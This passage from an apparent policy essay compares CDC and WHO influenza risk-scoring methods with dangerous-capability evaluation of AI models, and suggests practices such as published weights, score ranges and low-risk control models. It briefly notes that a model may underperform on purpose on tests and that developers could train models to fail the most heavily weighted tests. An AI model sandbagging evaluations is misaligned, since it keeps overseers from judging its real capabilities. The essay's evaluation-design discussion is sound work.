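The closest thing to a back-test is an April 2017 exercise in which WHO's experts used only information from before the 2009 pandemic to score a pig virus that had supplied six of the pandemic virus's eight gene segments. It scored between 5.46 and 6.03 for likelihood, which ranked it sixth or seventh out of 11, and 4.36 for impact, which ranked it tenth. Yamaji and colleagues regard this as proof of principle, but it is modest proof because several other viruses would have looked more urgent, even to experts who knew what had happened next. The low impact score is easier to defend because the 2009 pandemic was mild compared with earlier ones.

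A high score is also hard to interpret when no pandemic follows. WHO's highest likelihood score, 7.03, went to H7N9 bird flu in 2016, after 798 reported human cases in China, about 40 per cent of them fatal. In September 2017, China began a huge poultry vaccination campaign, and human cases fell sharply. The score may have been too high, or the campaign may have removed the danger. AI evaluators will have the same difficulty if a company adds strong safeguards to a model they rated dangerous and nothing bad happens.

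Whether H5N1 will cause a pandemic is still unknown. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) quotes the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, which counted five human cases in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. One patient died, but officials found no new cases among the patients' close contacts.

Agencies use the scores mainly to decide which viruses to study and which vaccines to prepare, but other considerations can outweigh a score. When the US government compared ten groups of H5N1 viruses to decide which vaccine to add to its stockpile, it picked a group that had not scored highest, partly because of production deadlines and existing contracts.

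The scores can also show where research is most needed. When CDC first assessed H7N9 in April 2013, no results were available yet on how well the virus spread between laboratory animals. CDC therefore calculated the emergence score with that element rated 1, 7 and 10, which gave 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. It explained the missing data and the range of scores to decision-makers. A month later, CDC rated the element 7 based on early results, and the emergence score was 6.2.

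New evidence can lower a score too. Known human cases of the variant H3N2 virus rose from 12 in 2011 to 321 by the end of 2012, but its emergence score fell from 6.5 to 6.1. Studies had found that many adults already had antibodies that reacted to it.

### Weaknesses of the scores

Trock and colleagues warn that the scores may seem more precise than they are. The panels are small. If the experts gave whole-number scores, the averages for the Texas virus are consistent with about four to seven people scoring each element. If four people scored human infections, one of them could change the emergence score by 0.22 by changing their own score by three points. CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025) reports that two newer H5N1 viruses scored at least 0.20 lower for emergence than the Texas virus. CDC sensibly treats the three as similar, because the ranges of scores that its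 experts considered acceptable overlap.

The elements also overlap, although CDC's experts meant them to be independent. Across the 11 assessments that Yamaji and colleagues report, average scores for receptor binding correlate at 0.91 with those for genomic characteristics and at 0.81 with those for transmission in animals. The sample is small, and some viruses appear in it twice. Still, a virus that is well adapted to mammals will probably score high on all three, much as a generally capable AI model does well on many tests.

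Adding the elements also assumes that each one's contribution doesn't depend on the others. *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* instead says that a virus's ability to spread and the severity of its disease result from interactions among its traits, people's immunity and the environment. A review of the cattle outbreak, *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, adds that such scores are useful only if scientists understand how pandemics emerge and have the relevant data.

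### What AI evaluators could adopt

Flu experts have some advantages over AI evaluators. Viruses evolve, but not in response to being tested, whereas a model may underperform on purpose and its developer can train it for the test. Flu experts also have a rough base rate from the four pandemics since 1900, while AI evaluators have no past loss-of-control catastrophes to count. Even so, nobody can convert a flu score of 5.79 into a probability.

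CDC and WHO also publish their elements and weights, while AI companies seldom explain how they combine test results into a verdict. If a company had to publish its weights before testing a model, it couldn't reduce the weight of worrying results afterwards. But publishing weights creates a risk for AI that it doesn't for influenza, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that count most without making the model any safer.

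Agreeing on weights would be difficult too. Nearly all the flu experts chose the same element as most important for emergence, but Stix and colleagues found that AI researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control even requires. Agreement is more likely for cyberattacks, whose stages are familiar. Evaluators would also have to keep prerequisites out of the average. They could first rule out any threat for which a model clearly lacks a prerequisite, then rank the rest by weighted score.

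The flu experts' scoring method is easier to copy. Each expert scores only elements in their own field, gives the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague, rates the quality of the data and writes down their reasons. The specialists who estimated cyber risk for SaferAI also gave ranges, but each had to estimate every factor in the model. A panel of AI experts would need access to unreleased models and private test results. Many of the people with that access work for the companies that make the models, whereas CDC doesn't make the viruses it scores.

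Evaluators could also handle untested components as CDC did in its first H7N9 assessment, by calculating the result with those components at their lowest scores, then again at their highest, and reporting the range. This takes almost no extra work, but a company that wants to release a model has little reason to publish the higher figure, so an outside evaluator would have to insist on it.

CDC's experts have also scored a duck virus that had never infected people. It got 2.28 for emergence and 2.38 for impact, which suggests that low-risk viruses do get low scores on this scale. AI evaluators could run the same check by including an old, weak model in every round. This would be one of the easiest practices to adopt, since such models are cheap to run and developers have no reason to hide what they can do.

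Speed is a bigger problem. CDC published its 2025 scores seven weeks after its experts submitted them on 14 March. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking less than four weeks after it began to suspect so. To keep up, an expert panel could review each threat model once or twice a year, while evaluators update the scores for individual components whenever they test a new AI model. *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza* describes a research network that already prepares data for both agencies' flu assessments. Government AI institutes could do the same for AI panels, which would then depend less on the companies' own tests.
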